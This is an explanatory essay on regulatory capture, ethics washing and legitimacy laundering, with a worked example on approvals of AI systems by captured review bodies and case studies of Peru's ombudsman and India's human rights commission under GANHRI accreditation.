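# Capture and legitimacy laundering: how AI safety and ethics bodies can lose their independence

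## What capture is and how an oversight body lends legitimacy

An oversight body is an organization that checks the conduct of a government, company or profession on behalf of people who cannot easily check it themselves. Examples include human rights commissions, financial regulators, election observers, company ethics boards and the institutes that test advanced AI models. These bodies gather information that outsiders lack, compare it with some standard and announce what they found. Some regulators can also fine a firm or close it, while many commissions and boards can only make recommendations.

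An oversight body is captured when it regularly serves the interests of its sponsor or those it oversees instead of the public. Legitimacy laundering is the practice of gaining credibility from a body that looks independent but cannot or will not act against its sponsor. Scholars of regulation have argued about capture since the 1950s, and critics of the technology industry have made similar charges about AI ethics boards and expert groups since about 2018.

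A government or company can have good reasons to pay for an honest watchdog. Inspectors find faults that managers miss or hide from their superiors. A clean report from a strict inspector also reassures customers, lenders and foreign governments, who could not otherwise tell a sound product or a fair court from a bad one. But this reassurance depends on what people believe about the inspector, so a sponsor may get it more easily from a body that only seems strict. Carpenter and Moss (2014) observe in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that an industry can answer its critics by pointing to the agency that is supposed to protect the public.

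### Capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Unlike private firms, the state has the power to coerce, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from it: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and enforced prices. As an example of such barriers, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with these arrangements because informing themselves and voting on every question would take far too much time and effort. They leave the decisions to representatives with wide discretion, whom a small group with a lot at stake can then influence.

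Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where rail hauls were long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped the load at 7,000 pounds for a truck serving two or more railroad stations and at 14,000 for a truck serving only one, which could not compete with the railroad. That rule is better evidence of railroad influence than the correlations, because it is hard to think of another purpose for it.

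Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in Stigler's article, though later writers tied it to his name. Those writers also inherited his doubtful method of inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object that an industry can benefit from a rule by accident, by mistake or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who noted that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

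Their own definition is stricter. Capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- state what the public interest is, in terms that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
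- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

The first step is harder than it sounds. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests that one workable measure is the purpose written into the statute.

Capture in this sense comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. In a later chapter of the same volume, Moss and Carpenter write that recent evidence no longer supports the older view of capture as all or nothing. Capture can also reduce regulation. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think most recent complaints concern this kind.

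Human rights commissions and ethics boards need the wider definition given at the start, which requires no proof of intent. A sponsor who builds a feeble body has nothing to push off course later, so the test of a policy shift would miss the plainest cases. The wider definition has a cost, since it makes over-diagnosis easier, and Carpenter and Moss already consider that the commoner error. A body that is merely short of money or badly run has not necessarily fallen to anyone. Capture by the state means that a government controls the body; capture by industry means that the companies under oversight do. ("State capture", confusingly, usually means private interests controlling the state.)

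### Three routes

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the courts had cut back the commission's functions until its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", yet it satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision. He expected it to lean further toward the railroads' view of things as it aged, so the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter does not prove capture. It records what one observer with a stake in the matter expected. But Olney's reasoning touches on all three ways an oversight body can end up serving the wrong interests.

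An oversight body can be weak by design. Its founders deny it powers, money or secure terms of office, or fill it with loyal members. Nobody has to bribe or threaten it afterward, because even an honest report would change nothing. (In Olney's case, the courts weakened the body later.) The signs are usually visible in its charter and member list on the day it opens.

Takeover is different, because the body once had real power and used it. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews economic models of how this happens. They include officials moving to and from jobs in the industry (the revolving door), lobbying through the supply of information, and coercive pressure. A regulator may want to serve the public and still back down when firms threaten political or legal retaliation. The evidence of takeover is a change over time, such as new members, a smaller budget, or fewer cases against powerful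 targets.

In the third route, officials who deal with an industry every day may adopt its assumptions and vocabulary until they struggle to see a problem any other way. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. It can happen even under a strong charter and without pressure, and the officials may not notice it. It is also the hardest kind to prove, because a regulator who agrees with the industry may simply be right. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if firms had deliberately worked to produce the agreement and it had harmed the public.

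### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is independence written into a body's charter or statute, through rules such as fixed terms, a separate budget and protection from dismissal. Actual independence is the ability to work without interference. Legal writers call the two *de jure* and *de facto* independence. The idea of formal independence came from research on central banks. According to *The independence of regulatory authorities*, statutes affect how autonomous a regulator is but don't fully determine it.

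The gap between formal and actual independence matters because governments often delegate decisions to independent agencies in the hope of better policy. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, note that this hope depends on a long causal chain, from formal independence to actual independence, then to decisions, and finally to outcomes. Maggetti (2007) examined the first link in 16 Western European regulatory agencies and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The sample was small, and all the agencies were in countries where courts generally enforce the rules. Where a government can ignore its own statutes, good rules probably guarantee even less. This is a problem for any standard that starts from a body's rules, including the Paris Principles, the UN standards for national human rights commissions.

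Authoritarian rulers have long made use of this gap. In *Political institutions in authoritarian regimes may look democratic*, Menteşoğlu Tardivo explains that rulers keep parties, legislatures and advisory councils because they fear coups and conspiracies, and institutions they control make both less likely. In a phrase Menteşoğlu Tardivo takes from the political scientist Andreas Schedler, they want the fruits of electoral legitimacy without the risks of democratic uncertainty. Legislatures in authoritarian regimes pass 95% of bills, against 76% in democracies. The difference is smaller than one might expect, and a high pass rate alone proves little, since a democratic government with a solid majority also gets most of its bills through. Whether the institution could refuse matters more. According to *Consultation, Co-Optation, and Crackdown*, regimes deliberately keep such institutions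 weak and dependent, and repressive governments have also become more involved in international human rights organizations.

### Legitimacy laundering and ethics washing

The nearest established term to legitimacy laundering is reputation laundering, which describes how corrupt elites buy respectability abroad. Aten (2022), in *Waking up to Reputation Laundering as a Mechanism for Transnational Kleptocracy*, warns that when oligarchs pose as independent business figures, nobody can tell who is advocating for whom. An oversight body can cause the same confusion. A board with no power can launder legitimacy even when its members are careful and sincere, and their sincerity makes the board more useful to its sponsor.

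Ethics washing is the corporate form, in which a company adopts ethics language, staff or boards that have no power to change its decisions. Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) traced the term to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May. Wagner complained that policymakers had begun to treat ethics as the "easy" or "soft" alternative to law. One example was a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner proposed minimum conditions for taking an ethics scheme seriously, including independent outside oversight, openness about the reasons for decisions, and a clear statement of what happens when the scheme conflicts with the law.

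The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the best-known accusation of this kind in 2019. He sat on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies, or 26 including industry lobby groups, and four experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included research on autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. By Metzinger's account, industry members pressed for the phrase "red lines" to be removed. The final guidelines contain neither that phrase nor "non-negotiable". In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the ethics debate "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". The mathematician Olle Häggström,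 who had worked with Metzinger on some of the drafting, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019).

By the three-part test, the case is suggestive but incomplete. The text changed, and two members, Metzinger and the consumer advocate Ursula Pachl, said industry representatives had pushed for the changes. But both were on the losing side, and the lobbyist whom Pachl named declined to comment. Metzinger also called the guidelines the best document on the subject anywhere, so it is hard to argue that they left the public worse off than having none. His larger claim was that companies cultivate ethical debate to delay or avoid regulation. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported that claim along with a reply from Christoph Lütge, who heads an AI ethics center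 in Munich founded with $7.5 million from Facebook. Lütge said that the outcome is what counts, whatever a company's motives.

Lütge's point is a good objection to any definition based on motive, since outsiders can rarely see motives. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, therefore define ethics washing by conduct, as signaling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways sufficiently aligned with it. A firm that behaves badly but never mentions ethics is not ethics washing. They propose judging ethics offices by their power. An office has power if it controls decisions or resources that other units depend on, so that abolishing it would seriously disrupt the organization.

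Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, describes the opposite mistake, in which critics who have seen enough sham boards start to treat moral philosophy itself as a public relations tool and lose a way of judging policies. Bietti was defending philosophy, but the same suspicion also harms honest boards.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose a company submits AI systems for review, and before the review the public thinks each has a 50% chance of being safe. An honest body approves 95% of safe systems and, because tests are imperfect, 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 200 systems, 100 of each kind, it approves 95 safe and 20 unsafe. So 95 of the 115 approved systems are safe, and an approval should raise the public's estimate of the chance that a system is safe from 50% to about 83%.

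A captured body approves everything. Its 200 approvals cover 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, so an approval carries no information, and confidence that an approved system is safe should stay at 50%. But a public that believes the body is honest will still raise its confidence to 83%. The sponsor gains those 33 percentage points of unearned confidence from laundering.

Now suppose the public suspects capture but cannot tell. If it sees an even chance, it should expect approval for 97.5 of every 100 safe systems (the average of 95 and 100) and for 60 of every 100 unsafe ones (the average of 20 and 100). Then 97.5 out of 157.5 approvals go to safe systems, or about 62%. Even a little suspicion does damage:

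| Chance of capture, in the public's view | Belief in safety after an approval |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 100% | 50% |

An honest body also loses credibility if the public cannot tell it from the shams. Its tests are as good as before, but its approval now moves belief by 12 points instead of 33. This hurts companies with safe products too, because they can no longer get a convincing certificate.

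In this example only an honest body ever refuses, so a refusal cuts belief in safety to about 6% however suspicious the public was. It also shows that the body is not captured. A long run of approvals raises suspicion of capture. If half of all submitted systems are unsafe, an honest body would approve five in a row only about 6% of the time, and a public that began with even odds on capture should become 94% sure of it. If the company submits only safe systems, an honest body would approve five in a row 77% of the time, and the same run should raise suspicion only to 56%. An unbroken record of approval is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the body reviewed.

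The model treats a verdict as a bare yes or no, though a published report may contain evidence that readers can check. It also assumes one public with one set of beliefs. Customers, investors, legislators and foreign governments know different amounts and want different things, and a sponsor may need to persuade only one of them. A legislator who would rather not regulate, or a government that wants to keep trading with a repressive neighbor, may welcome a weak commission because it lets them say that someone is looking into the matter. A sham can also work without being believed. As Menteşoğlu Tardivo notes, elections in authoritarian regimes signal to voters that opposition is pointless, and that message can get through to people who know the vote is rigged.

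## Human rights commissions under autocratic governments, and the case of Peru

A national human rights institution (NHRI) is a commission or ombudsman that a state creates to promote and protect human rights in its own country. In practice, an NHRI mostly investigates the state that funds it. Both democracies and dictatorships have them. *National human rights institutions* (Lacatus and Carraro, 2023) puts the number at 20 before 1990. By 2022, 120 had international accreditation and others operated without it. NHRIs are useful for studying capture by the state because many governments created them from the same template and then treated them very differently.

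### The Paris Principles

Staff of the few existing commissions drafted the template at a workshop in Paris in October 1991, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it two years later. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *What Are National Human Rights Institutions?* lists the main requirements. An institution needs a basis in the constitution or in statute, a broad mandate, independence on paper and in practice, members who represent all parts of society, and enough money under its own control. It should report every year on the state of rights in the country, cooperate with civil society and international bodies, and be free to take up any human rights issue.

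The institutions have their own association, the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI). Its accreditation committee reviews each member every five years and gives an A for full compliance with the Paris Principles or a B for partial compliance. The committee's members come from the institutions themselves, and NGOs often dispute its grades.

Two models fit the template, the commission and the ombudsman. A commission has several members, often from the law, universities, unions and religious groups. It advises on legislation, runs public education and looks into broad problems such as prison conditions. An ombudsman is a single official who takes complaints from individuals against the public administration, a role that dates back to Sweden in 1809. Since the late 1990s the two have become more alike, as ombudsmen took on human rights work and many commissions began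 to hear complaints. Both usually end an investigation with a recommendation, which the government may ignore.

The Paris Principles are strict on some points but loose on complaints. Under them, an institution "may" have authority to hear individual cases, so a government can withhold that power and its commission can still earn an A rating.

### Why autocrats create them

Autocratic governments create human rights commissions partly because of outside pressure. The UN has promoted these institutions since 1993 with advice and training, donor governments favor them, and the political scientist Dongwook Kim has linked their spread to the work of international NGOs. A government facing criticism over torture can announce a commission within months, which is much easier than reforming the police and gives diplomats something to cite at the next meeting.

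An A rating also allows an institution to speak at the UN Human Rights Council, including when the Council adopts the report on the institution's country under the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine one another's human rights records. A ruler who controls the institution therefore gains a second friendly speaker there, with more credibility than the ambassador.

The ruler expects these gains to bring little trouble, because the body can only make recommendations, the ruler hopes to choose its head, and the treasury can withhold its funding if it becomes a nuisance. Practically every African country now has at least one such institution. A dissertation on Africa published by EBA (2022), a Swedish expert group on aid, found that these institutions can be effective in protecting rights and improving government, but also that governments are tempted to interfere with them.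 This suggests that some of these governments had underestimated how much trouble the institutions would cause.

The United Arab Emirates announced a National Human Rights Institution in August 2021, a month before Dubai opened Expo 2020, a world's fair. The government said the institution would have financial and administrative independence. At the time, the country had not ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and its best-known human rights defender, Ahmed Mansoor, was serving a ten-year sentence for what he had written online. The timing is consistent with a wish for status but does not prove it. Outsiders would learn more if the institution publicly took up a case like Mansoor's.

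### How much the written rules matter

Linos and Pegram (2017), in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, tested whether formal safeguards make these bodies more effective. They coded 107 institutions for 22 safeguards, such as those on appointment, funding and powers. They judged effectiveness by the peer grades and a survey of 60 experts, 36 of whom replied. Each additional safeguard was associated with an increase of 0.12 of a grade in democracies and 0.06 in other states.

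At those rates, a full grade corresponds to about eight extra safeguards in a democracy and about 17 elsewhere, out of 22 on the list. A government that wants to look good therefore gains little by adding one or two. But the association persists in autocracies, whereas it should disappear if the rules there were only for show. Linos and Pegram single out a mandate to handle complaints as particularly useful, because it helps an institution win broad support. This is a little surprising, since most debate about independence concerns how members are appointed and removed.

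These numbers are only correlations. A government willing to tolerate a strong commission will probably also write it a strong statute, in which case the government's attitude explains both. The peer grades are also partly circular, because the accreditation committee reads an institution's founding law when it grades, so good rules raise the grade whether or not they change anything in the country. In 2016, for example, the NGO Alkarama protested that Qatar's National Human Rights Committee would keep its A despite its lack of independence from the executive. The expert survey partly avoids this problem, but 36 experts can provide only limited evidence about 107 institutions.

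Linos and Pegram's companion paper, *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), has a cleverer design and gives better reason to think that the rules have some force of their own. The effect of vague wording is usually hard to tell, because negotiators often settle on it where states are already reluctant. The Paris Principles are different because practitioners drafted them, and governments had almost no opportunity to dilute the controversial parts. The paper could therefore compare how states responded to firm and flexible terms within one non-binding text. Democracies and autocracies both followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian governments did little or nothing about the flexible ones, as if the drafters had left those tasks out. Autocrats were thus most likely to skip whatever the drafters had made optional, including hearing complaints.

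Lacatus and Carraro looked at the gap between formal and actual independence. They examined 187 countries and scored each institution's rules, as they stood in 2014, on four questions:

| Question | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the money come from? | Yearly vote in parliament | International donations | Ministry or government |
| Does the government take part in decisions? | Hardly or never | Yes, without deciding | Yes, with power to decide |
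| Who appoints the leaders? | The institution itself | Parliament | Government |
| To whom does it report? | Parliament | President and the public | Government or ministry |

A total of 16 counts as full independence, 13 to 15 as high and 9 to 12 as medium. Most institutions rated medium or high, and most of the fully independent ones were in Europe. Lacatus and Carraro then surveyed the 24 institutions in the Asia-Pacific about their actual independence, mainly in the Universal Periodic Review. Ten staff members replied, five of whom had taken part in a review. The respondents reported more independence in practice than their institutions had on paper. Lacatus and Carraro attribute this to capable leaders and good working relations with officials and civil society.

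That result agrees with Maggetti's finding that, for Western European regulators, formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. But the result rests on ten people's descriptions of their own employers. Staff of a captured commission have strong reasons not to say so, and they are probably less likely to respond.

Foreign donations can free a commission from relying on its own government for money. Lacatus and Carraro cite Afghanistan's commission, which was among the most active in the region with international funding. Donors could not keep it open after the Taliban took power, and it ceased to exist in 2022.

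### How Peru's ombudsman became a check

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990. In April 1992 he closed Congress with the army's support and purged the courts. Foreign governments suspended aid, and the Organization of American States pressed him to hold elections again. The constitution his supporters wrote in 1993 included an ombudsman's office, the Defensoría del Pueblo, largely to placate these critics. Fujimori did not hurry to set it up, and Congress passed its governing statute only in August 1995. The office opened in September 1996.

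Peru's constitution requires a two-thirds vote of Congress to elect the ombudsman. Fujimori's party held 67 of the 120 seats, 13 short of two thirds, so it needed votes from other parties. Congress elected the lawyer Jorge Santistevan. Removing him would also have required a two-thirds vote, and state bodies had a legal duty to cooperate with his inquiries.

Most of the ombudsman's work was routine. People complained about unpaid pensions, school fees, electricity bills and officials who delayed paperwork. The office received 16,478 complaints in 1997, its first full year. Linos and Pegram argue that these complaints gave the ombudsman a broad base of support. A person whose pension problem the office has solved has a reason to value it, whatever that person thinks of Fujimori. Officials learn to deal with the ombudsman on matters that threaten nobody. Thousands of small cases also reveal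 patterns, such as repeated complaints about one hospital or police station, and the ombudsman can then publish a report that is hard to dismiss as political. Attacking the office becomes politically riskier for the president, because its supporters are no longer just human rights lawyers in Lima.

Santistevan used the position to pursue matters that did threaten the government. He chaired a commission whose recommendations led Fujimori to pardon around 500 people whom anonymous judges had wrongly convicted of terrorism. His office published investigations of women whom state health workers had sterilized without proper consent. In 2000 it documented abuses in the election that gave Fujimori a third term, a few months before the government collapsed over a bribery scandal. The office was one of the few parts of the state that kept publishing unwelcome facts about Fujimori.

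By 2016 the yearly number of complaints had reached 130,616, nearly eight times the 1997 figure, while the population had grown by about a quarter. They are evidence of public demand more than of results. More branch offices or worse public services would also push the number up. Still, people rarely complain to an office they think is useless.

Chile, the comparison case, has a human rights institution with narrower public support than Peru's, even though Chile was richer and had stable democratic government and stronger courts. Chile went without an ombudsman despite repeated proposals after 1990. The National Human Rights Institute, which it opened in 2010, reports, educates, and can go to court over torture, disappearances and other grave crimes, but it has no general mandate to handle individual complaints. Chileans have no reason to contact it about a problem like a lost pension file,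 and it has had to build its reputation on the most divisive subjects.

Comparing two countries cannot settle the question, since they differ in many other ways. Chile's institute was also active, filing more than 2,000 criminal complaints, mostly against police, after the mass protests of late 2019. The comparison supports a more modest claim, that a complaints desk helps a new institution win allies before it needs them and that a good political setting does not make up for the lack of one.

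### Peru's ombudsman since 2023

Later Congresses weakened the office more quietly by leaving the top job empty. GANHRI noted that Peru had twice taken about five years to appoint an ombudsman. An acting head can do the work but lacks the mandate of a two-thirds vote in Congress.

The second gap ended in 2016, when Walter Gutiérrez, a former dean of the Lima bar association, was elected ombudsman by 94 votes to 27. According to Peru Reports' *Peru elects ombudsman for first time in five years*, the parties behind him had 83 votes, four fewer than they needed. The largest was Popular Force, the party of Fujimori's daughter Keiko. Gutiérrez responded to doubts about his independence by saying, "I do not answer to any political party, none."

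The office could still be useful under an acting head. When police and soldiers killed dozens of people during protests between December 2022 and March 2023, journalists relied on its running count of the dead. But one attempt to appoint a permanent successor had already failed, and the office's staff union had gone to the Constitutional Tribunal over the lack of transparency.

On May 17, 2023, Congress elected as ombudsman Josué Gutiérrez, a lawyer and former congressman who shares a surname with the 2016 appointee. Watermark Out News' *Peru’s new ombudsman makes homophobic comments before Congress* (2023) reports the vote as 88 to 24, one more than the 87 votes required. Congreso de la República's *Resolución Legislativa del Congreso que designa al Defensor del Pueblo* (2023) cites the same constitutional article and 1995 statute that had governed the office under Santistevan. On Lacatus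 and Carraro's scale, a body can score up to 15 out of 16 when parliament appoints its leader, and a change of ombudsman would not change Peru's score.

In September 2025 a coalition of 74 Peruvian civil society organizations complained to GANHRI. The coalition criticized the ombudsman's stance on a new amnesty law for soldiers, police and self-defense groups accused of abuses between 1980 and 2000, a period that covers most of Fujimori's rule. It also alleged:

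- that the process of choosing the National Board of Justice, which appoints and disciplines judges and prosecutors, had lacked transparency (the ombudsman had chaired the selection commission);
- that the office had restricted access to the archives of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission;
- that working conditions for staff had got worse, and that the office had suffered budget cuts and had a limited presence in the regions.

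The accreditation committee's secretariat forwarded the complaint to the ombudsman's office, asked for comments within a week, and then sent a reminder. The office acknowledged neither message, and in October the committee opened a special review of the office's A grade.

While the review was pending, Gabriela Mundo of the Due Process of Law Foundation argued in *When the guarantor fails* that silence of this kind damages an institution's credibility. She compared Peru with Nicaragua, whose institution has fallen from A to B status, and Venezuela, where the committee recommended in 2025 that the institution lose its status. In both cases, she wrote, the accreditation system had recognized the loss of independence and responded. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Peru 2025* listed the ombudsman's office among several state bodies that had lost their independence.

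The committee took a milder view, and in April 2026, after written answers and an interview, GANHRI let Peru keep its A status and closed the matter until the full review in 2027. The ombudsman's office had told GANHRI that it had dismissed nobody since 2023 and had only ended fixed or temporary contracts. It also said that it had challenged the amnesty law's constitutionality and opened the archives except for cases under investigation, and it suggested that some of its critics had acted in bad faith. The court challenge is a serious point in the office's favor, because anyone can check it and a wholly captured office would be unlikely to bring one. The answer about staff is weaker, because letting temporary contracts run out is an ordinary way to replace people without dismissing them. The committee ended by warning that the office should be more vigilant and independent in a national crisis,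 including by making timely public statements.

The office answered the review after ignoring two emails, so the threat of losing its A status had some force. But to outsiders, A status looks the same whether or not it comes with a list of concerns.

Keiko Fujimori became president in 2026. On August 27 Josué Gutiérrez said in a television interview that her popularity would easily rise by 20 to 30 points if she dissolved Congress, according to Crónica Viva's *Mirtha Vásquez solicita destituir e inhabilitar a Josué Gutiérrez* (2026). Gutiérrez's office exists because her father closed Congress. The constitution allows the president to dissolve only the lower house, and only in specific situations. Gutiérrez apologized on September 6, though opposition senators considered the apology conditional.

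*JP, Ahora Nación, Obras y Buen Gobierno presentan solicitud de remoción* (Yaya, 2026) reports that four opposition groups asked the Senate on September 17 to remove Gutiérrez. Besides the interview, they cited an audit by the Comptroller General of four people who had been in contact with the ombudsman's office before it hired them, some of them apparently without the required experience. Removal takes 40 of the 60 senators, so the two-thirds rule that would have protected Santistevan from Fujimori's majority also makes it harder for the opposition to remove Gutiérrez.

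A separate complaint by the senator Mirtha Vásquez accuses him of doing little for the victims of the protests and of challenging Peru's asset forfeiture law while a company linked to his sister faced a forfeiture case. These accusations come from political opponents and remain unproven. Correo's *Gutiérrez, el defensor que se olvidó del pueblo* (2026) similarly criticizes him for intervening in the cases of prominent politicians, and questions whether they are the most vulnerable people in Peru. It names the former presidents Dina Boluarte and Martín Vizcarra and the party leader Vladimir Cerrón, among others. They come from rival camps, so simple party loyalty does not explain the pattern. Favoring the political class in general would explain it better, but politicians have rights too, and the list alone cannot show that he favors them.

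There is fairly strong evidence from several sources that the ombudsman's office has become a weaker check, but it is less clear who benefits. Congress chose Gutiérrez, yet three years later he was speculating on television about how popular it would be to close Congress, which does not fit a simple account of one sponsor controlling the watchdog. Under the wider definition of capture, in which a body regularly serves those it oversees, Peru's ombudsman is a plausible case but not yet a demonstrated one.

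### Window dressing, and when it comes alive

Human Rights Watch expressed the skeptical view in the title of its 2001 report on African commissions, *Protectors or Pretenders?* On this view, a commission under an autocrat exists only for appearances, and it can do harm by giving the government something to show visitors and by diverting complaints that might otherwise have gone to a court or a newspaper. Skeptics can cite Venezuela and Nicaragua, and the fact that the Taliban easily did without a commission.

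Others reply that rulers often misjudge what they are creating. A statute written to impress donors still gives the next ombudsman the power to demand files. Wade Cole and Francisco Ramirez, whose work Linos and Pegram build on, followed countries from 1981 to 2004 and found that those with human rights institutions improved over the long run on torture, killings and disappearances, but not on civil and political liberties. One possible explanation is that governments more easily tolerate a body that restrains their jailers than one that helps their opponents organize. Like the safeguards study, this research shows a correlation.

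The two sides partly disagree about which cases are typical. Peru is the favorite example of a sham commission that began to do real work, and people remember it because it is dramatic. Nobody writes case studies of commissions that never did anything. Peru also had advantages that many autocracies lack, including a president who was short of a two-thirds majority, a complaints mandate, interested foreign donors and some newspapers that would print the ombudsman's reports. The UAE has no political parties, so its government does not have to bargain for votes.

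How well a supermajority rule protects independence also depends on how much the parties disagree. In 1996 the rule forced a dominant party to accept someone whom others trusted. By 2023 power in Congress was spread among many parties, but enough of them agreed on Gutiérrez, whom 74 civil society groups later reported to GANHRI. His five-year term runs until May 2028, about a year after the accreditation committee is due to review the office again.

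## India's National Human Rights Commission and the body that grades it

GANHRI's accreditation committee let Peru's ombudsman keep an A grade in April 2026. Its dispute with India has lasted much longer. The committee first raised concerns about India's National Human Rights Commission in 2011, and in March 2025 it recommended cutting the commission's grade from A to B. In October 2026 the commission still had its A. The case also tests the committee, because the Indian commission's chairperson sits on the board that hears challenges to the committee's decisions.

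### How the committee works

The committee has four members, one human rights institution from each of Africa, the Americas, Asia-Pacific and Europe. In autumn 2023 they were the institutions of South Africa, Honduras, Palestine and Greece, according to GANHRI's *Report and Recommendations of the Session of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation (SCA)* (2023). Staff of the UN human rights office act as its secretariat.

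An applicant sends in its founding law, its latest annual report, details of its staff and budget, and a statement of how it complies with the Paris Principles. NGOs can also submit reports. The UN staff write a summary of the issues, and the applicant gets a week to comment on it. The members then interview the applicant, and they must raise any damaging information it has not yet had a chance to answer. They try to reach consensus, but three votes are enough, according to GANHRI's *During the session*.

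An A grade gives an institution the right to speak at the UN Human Rights Council, where only member states vote, and the right to vote and hold office in GANHRI. According to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Guide to the international accreditation process*, B-grade institutions may attend GANHRI's meetings but cannot vote or hold office, so India's chairperson would presumably lose that seat on the board after a downgrade.

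An A officially means full compliance, but GANHRI's *After the session* acknowledges that no institution fully complies, and that the grade means the remaining problems are not serious enough to stop the institution from working effectively and independently. A B usually reflects several problems at once, though the institution may still do useful work.

The committee can take several steps against an institution with an A, and most of them leave the grade alone for a long time:

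| Step | When the committee takes it | Effect on the A grade |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | It has doubts about an application for renewal | None, usually for one year and normally for no more than two |
| Special review | Something has changed between renewals, such as the institution's law or its response to serious abuses | None during the review |
| Recommended downgrade | The institution has not dealt with serious concerns | None for one year |
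| Suspension | Exceptional circumstances, as in Niger after the 2023 coup | Immediate loss, if the board agrees |

Under GANHRI's *SCA Practice Note 2* (2017), an institution cannot challenge the opening of a special review, and members should bear in mind that an effective institution will also have critics.

In practice the committee prefers deferring an application to giving it a bad grade. At its autumn 2023 session it considered 13 applications for renewal, recommended an A for ten and deferred the other three, from Bahrain, Egypt and Uganda. One of the ten came from Argentina's ombudsman's office, whose top post had been vacant since 2009. The committee had deferred that application four times before asking GANHRI's board, the Bureau, what to do. The Bureau advised that an office could keep its status indefinitely if it otherwise complied and kept pressing for an appointment. This is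 fair to the staff, who cannot appoint their own head, but it also means that a government can leave the post empty for 14 years without affecting the grade.

The committee's recommendation stands unless the institution challenges it before the 16-member Bureau within 28 days. At least one Bureau member must support the challenge within 20 days, and it must have the support of at least four members from at least two regions within another 20. The Bureau debates the case only if the challenge meets both requirements. Under GANHRI's *SCA Procedure for Challenge Before the Bureau* (2017), members ask whether the committee has shown that the institution falls substantially short of the Paris Principles, and they may not consider new evidence. If they find the committee's case inadequate, they send it back to the committee to reconsider. An institution's supporters on the Bureau can therefore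 delay the outcome, but they cannot give it an A rating themselves.

### The complaints against India's commission

The committee's most persistent complaint is that police officers investigate the police. India's Protection of Human Rights Act requires the central government to provide the commission with a senior police officer and any other officers it needs. These officers are on loan from government service, which gives them a reason to go easy on colleagues. Victims of police torture may also be reluctant to describe it to another police officer.

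The commission defended the arrangement, according to the GANHRI committee's 2025 findings. It said that it takes only officers with exceptional records, that their experience helps it analyze forensic evidence, and that the government sends nobody without its approval. It called the worry about bias unfounded, but it also drafted a regulation that would let it use investigators from outside the police, and said the government had agreed in principle. The committee replied that this did not address its main concern, since the police would still be investigating and the law had not changed. Police experience is useful in this work, but the commission could get it by hiring retired officers.

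Much depends on these investigations. Joshi (2026), in *Justice Ujjal Bhuyan flags recommendation of international body to downgrade NHRC*, reports that Bhuyan, a Supreme Court judge, cited commission figures of 192 "encounter" deaths in 2025. In India, an encounter is a killing that the police describe as the result of a gunfight.

The government also supplies the secretary-general, who runs the commission's staff. The current one is a former civil servant who worked in the Prime Minister's Office. The Wire reported that the committee wants the commission to recruit for the post itself. Instead, the secretary-general received a third extension in July 2026, according to *India's national human rights institution is failing its responsibilities* (2026) by ISHR, a Geneva-based NGO.

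A committee of six selects the chairperson and members: the prime minister, the home minister, the speaker of the lower house, the deputy chair of the upper house and the two opposition leaders. The first four usually belong to the governing side, so the government can outvote the opposition. Opposition leaders formally dissented in December 2024, when V. Ramasubramanian, a retired Supreme Court judge, became chairperson. In Peru in 1996, by contrast, Fujimori's party needed votes from its rivals.

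India does not advertise posts on the commission. According to GANHRI, the commission argued that anyone may send in a nomination and that advertising would put off "men and women of high repute", who are not looking for jobs. But the existing method fills posts slowly. The chairperson's post was empty from June to December 2024 (Ahmad and Khan, 2025, *NHRC, Fall From 'A' Status And Its Fading Credibility*). Two of the six members' seats were vacant in March 2025, one since 2018 and the other since 2021, according to ISHR.

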